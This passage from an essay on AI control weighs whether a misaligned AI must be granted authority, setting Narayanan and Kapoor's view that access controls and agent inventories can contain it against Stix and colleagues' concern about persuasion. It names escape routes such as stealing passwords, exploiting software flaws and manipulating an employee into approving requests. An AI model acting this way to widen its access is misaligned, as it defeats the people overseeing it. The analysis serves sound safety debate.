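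The hardest question is whether a misaligned AI needs people to grant it authority. If it does, Narayanan and Kapoor's controls could contain even a very capable system, and a good inventory would show roughly how much damage it could do. If it can steal passwords, exploit software flaws or talk an employee into approving a request, the inventory shows only the access it starts with. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Stix and colleagues think future systems may be able to do so.

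Initial access still matters in either case, because an agent that can only use a calendar has fewer ways to gain more access than one with a shell and a cloud administrator's key. But an attacker can give an agent every account they have stolen, and no company's inventory of approved agents would list that agent.
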